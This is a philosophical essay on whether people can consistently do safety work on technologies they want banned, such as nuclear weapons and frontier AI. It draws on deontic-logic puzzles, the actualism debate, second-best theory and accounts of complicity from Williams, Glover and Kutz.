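# Doing safety work on technology you want prohibited

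## Who does safety work on things they want banned?

Some people work to make a dangerous technology safer while believing that the law should ban anyone from building or keeping it. The physicist Sidney Drell chaired a panel that reviewed the safety of American nuclear warheads for Congress in 1990, and from 2006 he helped start a campaign for a world without nuclear weapons (Jaffe and Jeanloz 2018, *Sidney D. Drell*). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, one of the few companies that build the most capable general AI models, in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that in "a wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world" nobody would let such a company try to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) with today's knowledge.

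Some people support safety work on a technology while also wanting it eliminated or slowed down. Drell (2010), in *Working toward a world without nuclear weapons*, argued for eliminating the weapons, and in the same article wrote of the smaller, short-range ones that while they remain "they and all nuclear material must be secured to the highest possible standards." The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving holds similar views about AI. He cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligence under control, and in June 2026 he told the interviewer Tom Reed that governments should slow the technology down now, or better, should have done so already.

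Whether doing safety work on a technology you want banned makes sense and does any good depends heavily on the kind of safety work and the kind of ban.

### Four kinds of safety work

Safety work here means work that aims to make harm from a technology less likely or less severe, without deciding whether the technology should exist. An engineer who fits a warhead with a less sensitive explosive is doing safety work, whatever she thinks of disarmament. Because the definition is based on the work's aim, it includes work that also has other effects. For example, alignment, the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, lowers some risks and also makes the product more appealing to customers.

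Some safety work prevents accidents. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) described the danger that a weapon might detonate unintentionally and scatter plutonium, or even produce a nuclear explosion. The government had already responded by temporarily removing one type of short-range missile from bombers on alert.

Other work assumes that people will use the technology deliberately and aims to limit the resulting harm. A landmine that disarms itself after a few weeks still maims soldiers, as intended, but it should not maim a farmer returning to the field a year later. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a safeguard against misuse, such as training a model to refuse to help with a weapon.

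Measuring and exposing a technology's dangers doesn't change the technology itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body where Irving was chief scientist, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a cyberattack. The findings then have to reach people who can act on them. Irving told Reed that other governments paid more attention to independent testing groups' work when the institute presented it alongside its own.

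The last kind is preparing defences, which means protecting potential victims, including by changing their surroundings. Irving's examples were defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and possibly AI persuasion. He pointed out that any government can start on these without waiting for another to agree.

Real jobs mix the four. Drell's panel set out to prevent accidents, but it also exposed danger. Its study documented faults that needed fixing, and Jaffe and Jeanloz mention that news reports at the time described American nuclear artillery shells being quietly brought home from abroad because of safety concerns.

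It helps to distinguish these kinds of safety work because a campaign for a ban needs to cite a harm, and each kind affects that harm differently. Preventing accidents and reducing harm in use both lessen it, so both may weaken the campaign's argument. How much they weaken it depends on which harm the argument rests on. Drell's case for abolishing nuclear weapons rested mainly on their spread to more states and perhaps to terrorists, and preventing accidental detonations does nothing to weaken that case. The case against landmines relies heavily on the harm to farmers, which self-disarming mines are designed to reduce.

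Measurement can help either side of the argument over a ban. A bad result gives campaigners evidence they probably couldn't have produced themselves, while a good result gives the developer something to show a regulator. Defences seem least tied to that argument. A country needs vaccines whether a pathogen comes from a legal laboratory, an illegal one or an animal, and defences remain useful if a ban fails or somebody breaks it. Still, a public that feels well protected may see less need for a ban.

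Who can do safety work also depends on access. Outsiders can develop a vaccine or harden a computer network, but making a warhead or a frontier AI model less prone to accidents usually requires working with the organisation that makes it, and often for it. This is why people who do such work are suspected of lending the organisation respectability.

### Prohibition, moratorium and conditional prohibition

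A prohibition, or ban, is a binding rule against developing, holding or using a technology. It may cover only one of those activities. A moratorium is a halt that is temporary or lasts until stated conditions are met, and it need not be legally binding.

Nuclear testing has had both a moratorium and a treaty prohibiting it. President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium on American underground tests in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996, prohibits all nuclear test explosions but doesn't require states to give up existing warheads. It takes effect only when 44 states with nuclear capability have ratified it. Drell counted 35 ratifications among them in 2010, and the United States was one of the nine missing. By then the American moratorium had lasted almost eighteen years as a policy that a later president could reverse.

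In March 2023, 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, signed the best-known proposal for an AI moratorium, an open letter asking for a six-month pause on developing powerful systems (Fortune, 2023). A pause of that type expires on schedule, whether or not anyone has shown that anything has become safer.

A conditional prohibition is a binding rule with stated conditions for lifting it. Like a moratorium, it may end, but only once somebody shows that the conditions hold. The main example is a statement published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and strong public support. Descriptions of the proposal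 vary, even among people close to it. Hardin (2026) used the word "prohibition" in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, while SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote of a "suspension" on the day the statement was published. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures.

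Under a conditional prohibition, safety research is the way to end the ban, so a person can support the ban and do the research as parts of one plan. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a detailed plan of this kind by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. In their scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and researchers use a cautious decade to solve alignment. Someone who wants a technology permanently banned can't use safety work this way. An abolitionist, for example, wouldn't accept any improvement in warhead design as a reason to bring warheads back.

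Many people also want more than one measure at once. Irving described to Reed a scale of government action that runs from defensive work, to a last-minute pause, lasting a few months, before developers train an especially dangerous model, to a treaty for a longer slowdown across several countries. During the pause, developers could move staff from capabilities to safety and use methods that he estimates are two to ten times slower. He thinks governments should try for all of these measures and see how far up the scale they get.

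### Wanting a ban, expecting one and campaigning for one

Someone who wants a technology banned but doesn't expect a ban has an obvious reason to prepare for a world without one. People often find such preparation odd because they confuse wanting a ban with expecting or campaigning for one. Wanting a ban means thinking the world would be better with it, expecting one means thinking it likely, and campaigning for one means putting time, money or reputation into bringing it about.

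Carlsmith says at length that he wants a halt and hopes to help bring it about, but that doing so is "not the current focus of my work". Drell campaigned for abolition but conceded that the politics were harder than the physics.

It is hard to say how many people inside the AI companies are in Carlsmith's position, but public signatures give a lower limit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six current staff of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed the October statement, but nobody from the leadership of those three companies did. Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI was the only chief executive to sign among the eight companies the institute checked.

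A milder request drew far more employee signatures. In July 2026, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, put the number of employees who signed at more than 1,300. The comparison is rough because nine months separate the two texts and the organisers of the October statement sought signatures from the general public. Even so, the difference between 15 and 1,300 employee signatures suggests that employees find it much easier to ask for the means to slow down than to ask for a prohibition.

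More than fifteen people may want the prohibition. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński argue that many of the worried people who join AI companies would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) to the present race, and urge them to say so openly. Company restrictions are one ordinary reason for staying silent. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI tightened control over what staff could publish and post from about 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, in which a former employee remembers OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms that let him publish freely if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, except that he needs the company's approval to write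 about his work there.

Fear of a technology is a poor guide to who wants it banned. When the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two colleagues who stayed agreed with much of it. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. Neither remark amounts to a call for a ban, since someone may believe that AI could kill everyone and also that a careful company should keep developing it.

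### Two charges and a reply

Critics bring two charges against people who do safety work on a technology they want banned.

One criticism of people who do safety work on technology they want banned is that they contradict themselves. If nobody should build the technology, the critic says, then nobody should help build a better version of it. One reader of Carlsmith's essay commented that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then reaches the opposite conclusion. The reader also suspected self-deception, but that is a separate accusation, because a sincere person can still hold contradictory views.

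The other charge is legitimation, meaning that safety work makes a technology look acceptable and so easier to build, sell or keep. A less harmful version of the product may leave opponents with less to object to. Outsiders may also notice that respected and worried experts work somewhere and conclude that the place must be in good hands. Carlsmith lists this second effect among the arguments against his own move. He fears that safety-minded staff signal more endorsement of a company than they feel, which would win it unearned trust, and he wrote the essay partly to correct that signal in his own case. The charge is about effects, so whether it is true of someone doesn't depend on whether they are honest or their views are consistent.

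The main reply is that the technology will exist anyway, and that safety work will mean fewer people get hurt. Drell hardly had to predict the first part, because the world already held about 20,000 nuclear bombs when he wrote in 2010. For superintelligence, it is a forecast of what companies and governments will choose to do, and some of the forecasters work for those companies. Coxon challenged this claim when he asked researchers whether they should get on with their work because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

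He was addressing lab researchers in general, including those who do no safety work, and the reply requires stronger assumptions for some of them than for others. An engineer who trains more capable models needs to believe that someone else would do the same job if she refused, perhaps with less care. A colleague who tests those models for dangers needs to assume only that the models would exist whether or not he tested them, and that his testing prevents more harm than it causes by making the company look safe.

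## Is it contradictory to say "do not build this" and "build it safely"?

Ordinary moral advice often takes this form. You shouldn't hurt your friend, but if you do, you should apologise. You should return library books on time, but if you don't, you should pay the fine. Philosophers call the second duty in each example a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies once someone has broken the first. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, we need such duties because most of us neglect our primary duties from time to time, and it still matters what we do next.

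"Don't build this, but if you do, build it safely" looks consistent. A critic can object that nobody can build a thing safely without building it, so anyone who calls for safe building is calling for building. This argument is valid in the best-known logic of obligation, but two puzzles from that field show why logicians think the problem is in the logic and not the advice.

### Two puzzles about broken duties

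Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds the symbol O to ordinary logic, where O(p) means "it ought to be that p". O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, meaning every possible world where nobody violates a duty. In this system, p and not-p can't both be obligatory. The logician Xavier Parent avoids the name "standard" because it suggests that logicians still accept the system as such.

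One reason they don't is a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four could easily be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic, though, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to.

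You can remove the contradiction by rewriting sentence 3 in the style of sentence 2, as "it ought to be that if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them." But Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any statement about what ought to be if he doesn't go is trivially true, including that he burns their house down. On this reading, saying that nobody should build a technology already implies that if they build it, they should build it recklessly, which can't be what the advice means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) reports nearly universal agreement that the standard system can't express sentences like Chisholm's third.

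James Forrester's "gentle murder" case, from 1984, is closer to the critic's argument. Write k for "Doe kills his mother" and g for "Doe kills his mother gently". The derivation runs as follows:

1. O(not-k): Doe ought not to kill his mother.
2. If k, then O(g): if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently.
3. k: he does kill her.
4. O(g): he ought to kill her gently, from 2 and 3.
5. g entails k: killing her gently is a way of killing her.
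6. If O(g), then O(k), from 5, by the rule that obligation passes to whatever the obligatory act entails.
7. O(k): he ought to kill her, from 4 and 6.
8. Not O(not-k), from 7, because the system rules out conflicting obligations. This contradicts line 1.

If you replace killing with building and gentle killing with safe building, line 7 says that the company ought to build the technology.

The problem arises at line 6. The rule used there follows from two assumptions of the system: that every logical truth is obligatory, and that if a conditional and its "if" part are both obligatory, so is its "then" part. If g entails k, then "if g, then k" is a logical truth and therefore obligatory, so if g is obligatory, k is too. The rule looks harmless in most cases. For example, if you ought to visit Uppsala, you ought to visit Sweden. In Doe's case, however, it turns a limit on how he kills into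 an obligation to kill.

Philosophers disagree about how to resolve the paradox. Forrester suggested giving up the rule. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thought the paradox came from an ambiguity about what the "ought" covers. On his reading, if there is a murder, the "ought" applies to its being gentle, not to its happening. Joaquin argues in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* that Forrester formulated the case badly. One of the most popular approaches keeps the rule and changes how the logic treats line 2.

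### Reading both pieces of advice off one ranking

The standard system only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, so it can't represent one unacceptable world as better than another. Contrary-to-duty advice depends on that comparison. Logicians fix this by ranking worlds from best to worst and introducing a dyadic (two-place) obligation, O(B/A), read "B ought to be the case, given A". It is true if, among the worlds where A holds, B holds in all the best ones.

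Someone who wants a technology banned but also wants it to be safe might rank three outcomes like this:

1. no deployment
2. safe deployment
3. unsafe deployment

The same ranking of outcomes supports both pieces of advice, and they don't conflict because they answer different questions. The best outcome is no deployment, so nobody should deploy the technology. If someone deploys it anyway, the best remaining outcome is safe deployment, so they ought to deploy it safely.

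Forrester's argument now stops at line 4. The ranking supports "safe deployment, given deployment", but not "safe deployment" on its own, because the best outcome on the full list contains no deployment at all. The rule that caused the problem still works within a condition. It takes us from "given deployment, deployment ought to be safe" to "given deployment, there ought to be deployment", but that conclusion is trivial, since every outcome left on the list is a deployment.

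The same method handles Chisholm's puzzle. The best outcome is that Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and if he stays at home, the best remaining outcome is that he doesn't mislead them. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), the ranking approach can also represent duties with exceptions, which the older method couldn't do either. For example, a duty to keep appointments can give way when you pass a road accident.

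People with other rankings would give different advice. A person who puts safe deployment first, no deployment second and unsafe deployment last is saying "build it safely or not at all". That person wants a safety requirement, and a ban only while nobody can meet it. Someone who puts no deployment first might still prefer unsafe deployment to safe deployment, perhaps because a safe version would spread further or because an early accident would bring on a ban. This person's advice, "don't build it, and if you do, don't make it safe", is also consistent, though it sounds perverse.

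Doing safety work while supporting a ban is not enough to show that someone is contradicting themselves. A critic has to show that the person relies on two incompatible rankings of the possible outcomes. A company's staff could do this if they told legislators that no deployment would be best and told customers that a safe product was better than none.

### Objections to the repair

A conditional obligation applies only if some condition is met. Once the condition is met, you would like to drop the "if" and conclude that the company simply ought to make its product safe. Logicians call this step factual detachment. The ranking method doesn't allow it. If it did, line 4 of Forrester's argument would follow again, and so would the contradiction.

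The method does allow a different step, deontic detachment, which starts from another obligation instead of a fact. If Jones ought to go, and ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, then he ought to tell them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the original contradiction to using the two kinds of detachment together. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, describe two quite different conditional operators proposed for the puzzle and find that each captures only part of what "ought" means. This is a real drawback, because an engineer deciding what to do needs an instruction that applies to her actual circumstances.

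A common answer is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled. The philosopher Judith DeCew argued in 1981 that the condition must be both true and too late to change. If I am not going to keep my promise but still could, I ought to keep it, and it doesn't yet follow that I ought to apologise.

This makes a large difference to who can use the argument for safety work. Drell could use it, because the warheads already existed. A company that announces it will build superintelligence regardless, and concludes that its duty is therefore to build it safely, is treating its own choice as settled. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in criticising a related theory, an obligation would be too easy to escape if you could do it by deciding not to fulfil it. The company's duty not to build stays in force as long as the company can stop. An employee who can't stop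 it is in a different position, because the company's decision is largely settled as far as she is concerned. (Whether she then shares the blame for the project is a separate question.)

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed the theory criticised there. They distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones, which take into account what the people concerned have decided to do. Someone who has decided to break a promise has an ideal obligation to keep it without apologising and an actual obligation to apologise. He can't fulfil both, so he needs to know which to act on. If only the actual obligation guides action, he can escape having to keep the promise just by deciding to break it.

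Some repairs also fail to distinguish breaking a duty from cancelling it. Daniel Bonevac's logic, for instance, treats conditionals as rules with exceptions. In Chisholm-type cases, the duty that follows from the facts takes precedence, and the duty that follows from the ideal can no longer be derived. But if you skip the meeting with your friend, you have broken your promise, and nothing has cancelled it. The distinction matters for technology because somebody who says "the ban failed, so now we should build it well" may mean either that building has become acceptable or that it is still wrong, and only the second view gives them a reason to keep campaigning.

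There is also no agreement on how to rank outcomes. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* argues that a preference relation avoids the standard paradoxes, but leaves open which type would be best. For a technology, the choice is partly moral. Someone who ranks outcomes by deaths may order them differently from someone who thinks holding the weapon is wrong even if it never goes off.

These objections are serious for anyone designing a logic, but they do little to support the critic's case. Logicians use Chisholm's sentences to test their systems, and when a system makes them contradictory, nearly everyone concludes that the system is at fault.

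### Advising someone who won't do their best

So far the ranking covers only what is best under a given condition, not which conditions you may take for granted. Should an adviser who expects a ban to fail plan around what governments will do, or hold them to what they could do?

Philosophers have argued over a smaller version of this question since the 1970s. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in their 1986 article "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate job. If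 she agrees and never writes them, the student gets no job. She is able to write the comments, but she wouldn't write them if she agreed to.

Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she ought to decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed.

Both views have uncomfortable implications. Possibilism implies that the professor has a duty that leads to the worst outcome if she acts on it, however high the stakes. Actualism seems to excuse her from helping merely because she is unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow, but he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, in which case he will stop there. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one person today.

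Jackson and Pargetter defended a form of actualism that accepts two obligations at once. The professor ought to decline if the options are agreeing or declining now, but she ought to agree and then write the comments if the options are whole courses of action. She can't do both, and in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) they admit that this looks like a refutation. They answer that she can still avoid doing anything wrong, because the reason to decline is that she wouldn't write the comments, and that reason would disappear if she agreed and wrote them.

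However, they must deny a principle most people accept without noticing: if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. They hold that the professor ought to agree and write, but deny that she ought to agree. The principle is closely related to the rule that caused the trouble in Forrester's case, since agreeing and writing entails agreeing.

Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether to spend the year negotiating a ban on a dangerous technology or passing safety standards for it. The best result is that the government completes the ban, and the second best is good standards. The worst is that the government starts on the ban, loses interest and ends the year with neither. The adviser expects the government to lose interest, although only its own lack of will would prevent it from finishing.

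An actualist tells the minister to pass the standards. A possibilist thinks the government ought to pursue the ban, but she may still recommend the standards, because as an adviser she also has to do the best she can. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, gave the example of a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should tell him to turn left. Feldman concluded that the best available advice is sometimes false.

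That conclusion is awkward for public debate. In a private briefing, a minister may be the only listener, but a false public statement about what governments ought to do also reaches voters, journalists and other governments, some of whom might have acted on the true one. As a third option, the adviser can say, "You ought to see a ban through. If you won't, pass the standards." Possibilists themselves rely on this distinction between unconditional and conditional duties when critics accuse them of recommending disasters.

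Michael McKinsey extended the idea to several levels. Suppose Ben can press one of three buttons, killing one, two or three people, or press none. If he presses the third, he has failed in a primary duty to press nothing, a secondary duty to press the first and a further duty to press the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the views that try to keep what is right in both camps. The philosopher Travis Timmerman favours another view, which separates two senses of "ought". In one sense, a person ought to do the best they can. The other, practical sense takes their expected failings into account. He says ethicists haven't worked out which view is correct.

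For an adviser, the most useful compromise may be securitism. Roughly, securitists say that you should plan on your own future good behaviour only if you can secure it by what you intend now. You should treat later choices that you can't secure like other people's choices, as facts to work around. In the minister's case, this turns a philosophical dispute into the practical question of whether the government can do something this year, such as signing a treaty with penalties, that would keep it from giving up next year. If it can, it should pursue the ban.

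Actualists and possibilists disagree about how to treat a person's own future choices, so whether someone needs to settle the dispute depends on how much control they have over whether the system is built. A safety engineer with no say in the decision can take it as given on either view, but her company's chief executive has to settle the dispute because the decision is the executive's own. Groups fall in between. A thousand employees might each correctly think that the project would continue without them, even though it couldn't continue if they all left. This is one reason Coxon's challenge to researchers who say "it's happening anyway" has some force even when each of them is right.

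Most of this literature assumes that there is a fact about what a person would do, but real advisers can only estimate the odds. *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the dispute for an open future, in which such choices aren't fixed in advance. Suppose a completed ban is worth 10, good standards 6 and an abandoned attempt 0. Trying for the ban is worth more than the standards only if the chance of completing it is above 60 percent. Two advisers with the same ranking can therefore give opposite recommendations if one puts that chance at 70 percent and the other at 50.

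### When part of the ideal is out of reach

If the best outcome is unavailable, the adviser can go wrong by trying to get as close to it as possible. Economists call this problem the theory of the second best. Gradoz (2025) writes in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* that they associate it above all with a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Lipsey and Lancaster considered an economy that is at its best only when several conditions all hold. They showed that if one condition can't be met, the best remaining outcome generally involves departing from the others as well.

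Suppose a monopolist makes a chemical and pollutes a river. An ideal economy would have neither the monopoly nor the uncontrolled pollution. If the government can't control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may make things worse. The monopolist holds back production to keep its price high, whereas competing firms would make more of the chemical and pollute more. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states that, in general, when two or more conditions for an ideal economy fail, fixing one of them may not help and breaking another might improve the outcome.

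The same can happen with a technology that someone wants banned. In that person's ideal world, nobody builds it and scientists publish everything they learn about it. If the ban fails, open publication may give a careless developer the knowledge they lacked to build it. Similarly, it would be best if every developer stopped, but if only the careful ones stop, the technology is left to the careless ones. People who work at AI companies often make this last argument.

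Safety work can go wrong for the same reason. A safer product looks closer to the ideal, but if nothing limits how much people use it, they may use it so much more that total harm rises.

The theory is not an argument for joining in. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* argues that once you accept it, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including leaving things as they are. A developer therefore can't assume that either abstaining or carrying on carefully helps, and has to show how its choice would affect rivals, the speed of development and the chance of a ban. *Assessing ideal theories* argues similarly about politics that reformers need to compare the actual effects of the steps they propose, but that the theory doesn't show they should stop aiming at an ideal.

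### Consistent advice can still compete

Because the ranking method takes its condition as given, whether "given deployment, it ought to be safe" holds doesn't depend on how likely deployment is, or on whether saying the sentence makes deployment more likely. Both matter a great deal to someone giving advice in public.

Suppose the minister's adviser recommends a ban and, failing that, safety standards. The minister passes the standards in spring because they are easier. By autumn, companies have certificates to show, officials have jobs enforcing the rules, and Parliament has moved on. An attempt at a ban might now have a 40 percent chance of success, down from 65 percent in January. With the values above, the attempt was worth making in January but no longer is. The adviser's two recommendations were consistent, and the second was sound on its own terms, but following it made a ban less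 likely to succeed.

The standards and the push for a ban could also help each other. Inspectors who enforce the standards might find faults that persuade Parliament to pass the ban, or the threat of a ban might make companies accept stricter standards than they otherwise would. The adviser can't tell from the ranking whether the two will help or hinder each other.

Her advice, "Don't build it, but if you do, build it safely," is easy to shorten. A company can accurately quote only the second half in a brochure, and a reader who sees only the brochure will think that she supports the product.

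## Does making a harmful project safer make you complicit in it?

An adviser can say "don't build it, but if you do, build it safely" without joining the project, but a safety engineer usually has to join it. Even if her views are consistent, she may still be complicit, meaning that her contribution makes her share responsibility for a wrong that others commit.

### George and the weapons laboratory

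In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart argued that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Bernard Williams disagreed, and one of his examples was a chemist called George.

George has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue even if George refuses. The post will then go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. That is partly why the older man wants George to take it.

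Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the research would slow down. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and he also objected to the reasoning behind it. If only results matter, you are as responsible for what you fail to prevent as for what you do, an idea he called negative responsibility. George would then be as responsible for what his rival would do in the laboratory as for his own work there.

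Williams's main argument is about integrity. People build their lives around commitments, and one of his examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A consequentialist counts George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many and finds that the salary, the children and the rival's zeal outweigh it, so George has to work on weapons. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside what his life is about whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences. He called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity."

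The usual reply is that George is being squeamish, and that other people will be harmed so that he can keep his conscience clear. Williams answered that calling George squeamish adds no new fact. George's reluctance expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it isn't just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against the salary, and the charge doesn't show that his judgement is mistaken.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover took the consequentialist side in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), arguing that you can overrule a moral feeling without losing your integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals, for example, may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was too strong. Glover also suspected that people who put their own integrity first are too possessive about their virtue. He retold a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an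 angel uses an onion, the one thing an old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

Williams thought integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one, the captain will free the rest. Williams supposed that the consequentialist is probably right about Jim, though wrong about George. He gave no rule for telling such cases apart, but suggested asking how far an objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed.

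In Williams's example, George would still be developing weapons, only more slowly, whereas a safety engineer makes a weapon less likely to hurt anyone by accident. Her job may be a way of acting on a commitment to reducing deaths, but accepting it would break a commitment to having no part in such weapons, however many people she saved. Williams's argument counts heavily against the job only if she holds the second commitment.

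### Would somebody else really do it?

The older chemist relies on replaceability, the claim that if you refuse a job, someone else will do it, perhaps worse. Most of Glover's paper is about arguments of this type. He noticed that they would also excuse contract killers and police torturers, since somebody else is always willing to do those jobs. Even so, he thought people who care about consequences couldn't simply dismiss the argument.

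Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejected the natural retort "What if everyone reasoned that way?" A fair version of the question has to include every fact that affects the outcome. It becomes something like "What if every biologist offered weapons work accepted it whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise have done so?" About as much weapons research would get done as before, so we learn no more than we did by asking about one biologist. If the question ignores how other people will behave, the resulting advice can be disastrous. For example, a country might disarm alone because it would be good if all countries did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

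Sometimes one person's choice changes what others choose. Glover called a repeating effect of this kind a spiral. When people stop buying a currency, others lose confidence in it and stop buying it too. Recruitment to a weapons laboratory could work the same way, with each respected chemist who joins making the next one more comfortable about joining. In that case, even if someone else would have taken George's post, most of the harm he does by taking it may come from making others more willing to join.

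Glover also rejected the idea that an effect too small to notice counts as no effect. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead, and no bandit noticeably harms any villager. The villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concluded that if a hundred people's acts together do noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

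That reasoning works for harms that build up gradually, but some harms have a sharp threshold. A laboratory with 50 posts and 500 equally good applicants can still fill every post if 450 of them decline. The 451st refusal is the first to leave a post empty. An applicant who knows that refusals are far below that number can't claim that hers will slow the work.

Someone who refuses such work may still do some good if people notice. If George takes the job, the applicant he beats will probably just complain about the job market. If George turns it down on principle, Glover thought, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, because acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite, and look for more useful work, which the rival might not have been as free to do. But Glover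 admitted that a refusal by somebody like Bertrand Russell would get far more attention than one by most scientists. These side effects may be too weak to matter for an unknown scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. Glover thought that such a person should accept the argument and take the job, though he added, half joking, that one sometimes shouldn't publish this conclusion.

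A weapons designer who says that someone else would do his job is arguing that he adds no harm, but a safety engineer who says the same is also admitting that she adds no safety. To justify joining, she has to believe that nobody as good would do her work if she didn't. That may be true if many people want to build the technology and few know how to make it safe, but AI researchers who say that "someone else will build it" haven't shown that it is.

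George would also have to deceive his employer, because the older chemist wants him to take the job and work slowly. Glover considered a scientist who takes a weapons job and does as little as possible without getting fired, and warned that people find it hard to confine so much deceit to one part of their lives. A safety engineer might avoid this problem, since she can do her job well and tell everyone what she is doing.

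### Two accounts of complicity

Glover asked whether taking the job makes things worse, but people can share the blame for something that would have happened anyway. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that you are accountable for a wrong when you intentionally take part in it with others. He wrote that this holds "independently of the actual difference I make" (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018).

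Kutz bases complicity on participatory intention, which means acting in order to do your part in something a group is doing. If I buy wine and you buy cheese for our picnic, each of us is doing our part. One airman among the many who bombed Dresden may have had no effect on how many civilians died. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that the airman nevertheless has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm, which someone at home in Iowa doesn't have, and that he owes at least regret and self-scrutiny.

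Two of Kutz's other examples resemble the safety engineer's case. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it also uses them to make landmines. In the other, a pacifist named Miriam works in a university laboratory funded by the Defense Department, where she researches a technology with likely military uses. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she can't separate herself from it by describing her part narrowly.

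An engineer who says she only does the safety work is offering a defense much like that of one who says she only works in the lab. If her job is to get a weapon ready for use, Kutz would hold her accountable for the weapon even if she opposes it and the project could easily manage without her. An outside inspector has a better defense. She may be looking for faults that would justify stopping the project, in which case she isn't doing her part in building it, even if the builders later quote her report.

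Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz says Miriam couldn't plausibly keep up her story about herself, but some people are very good at self-deception. Pauer-Studer would instead ask whether the story is coherent, given the institution's rules and aims. A basketball player may break a rule now and then, but he can't reject the rules of the game and still be a basketball player. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge whose professional role depended on the principles of the organisation he served.

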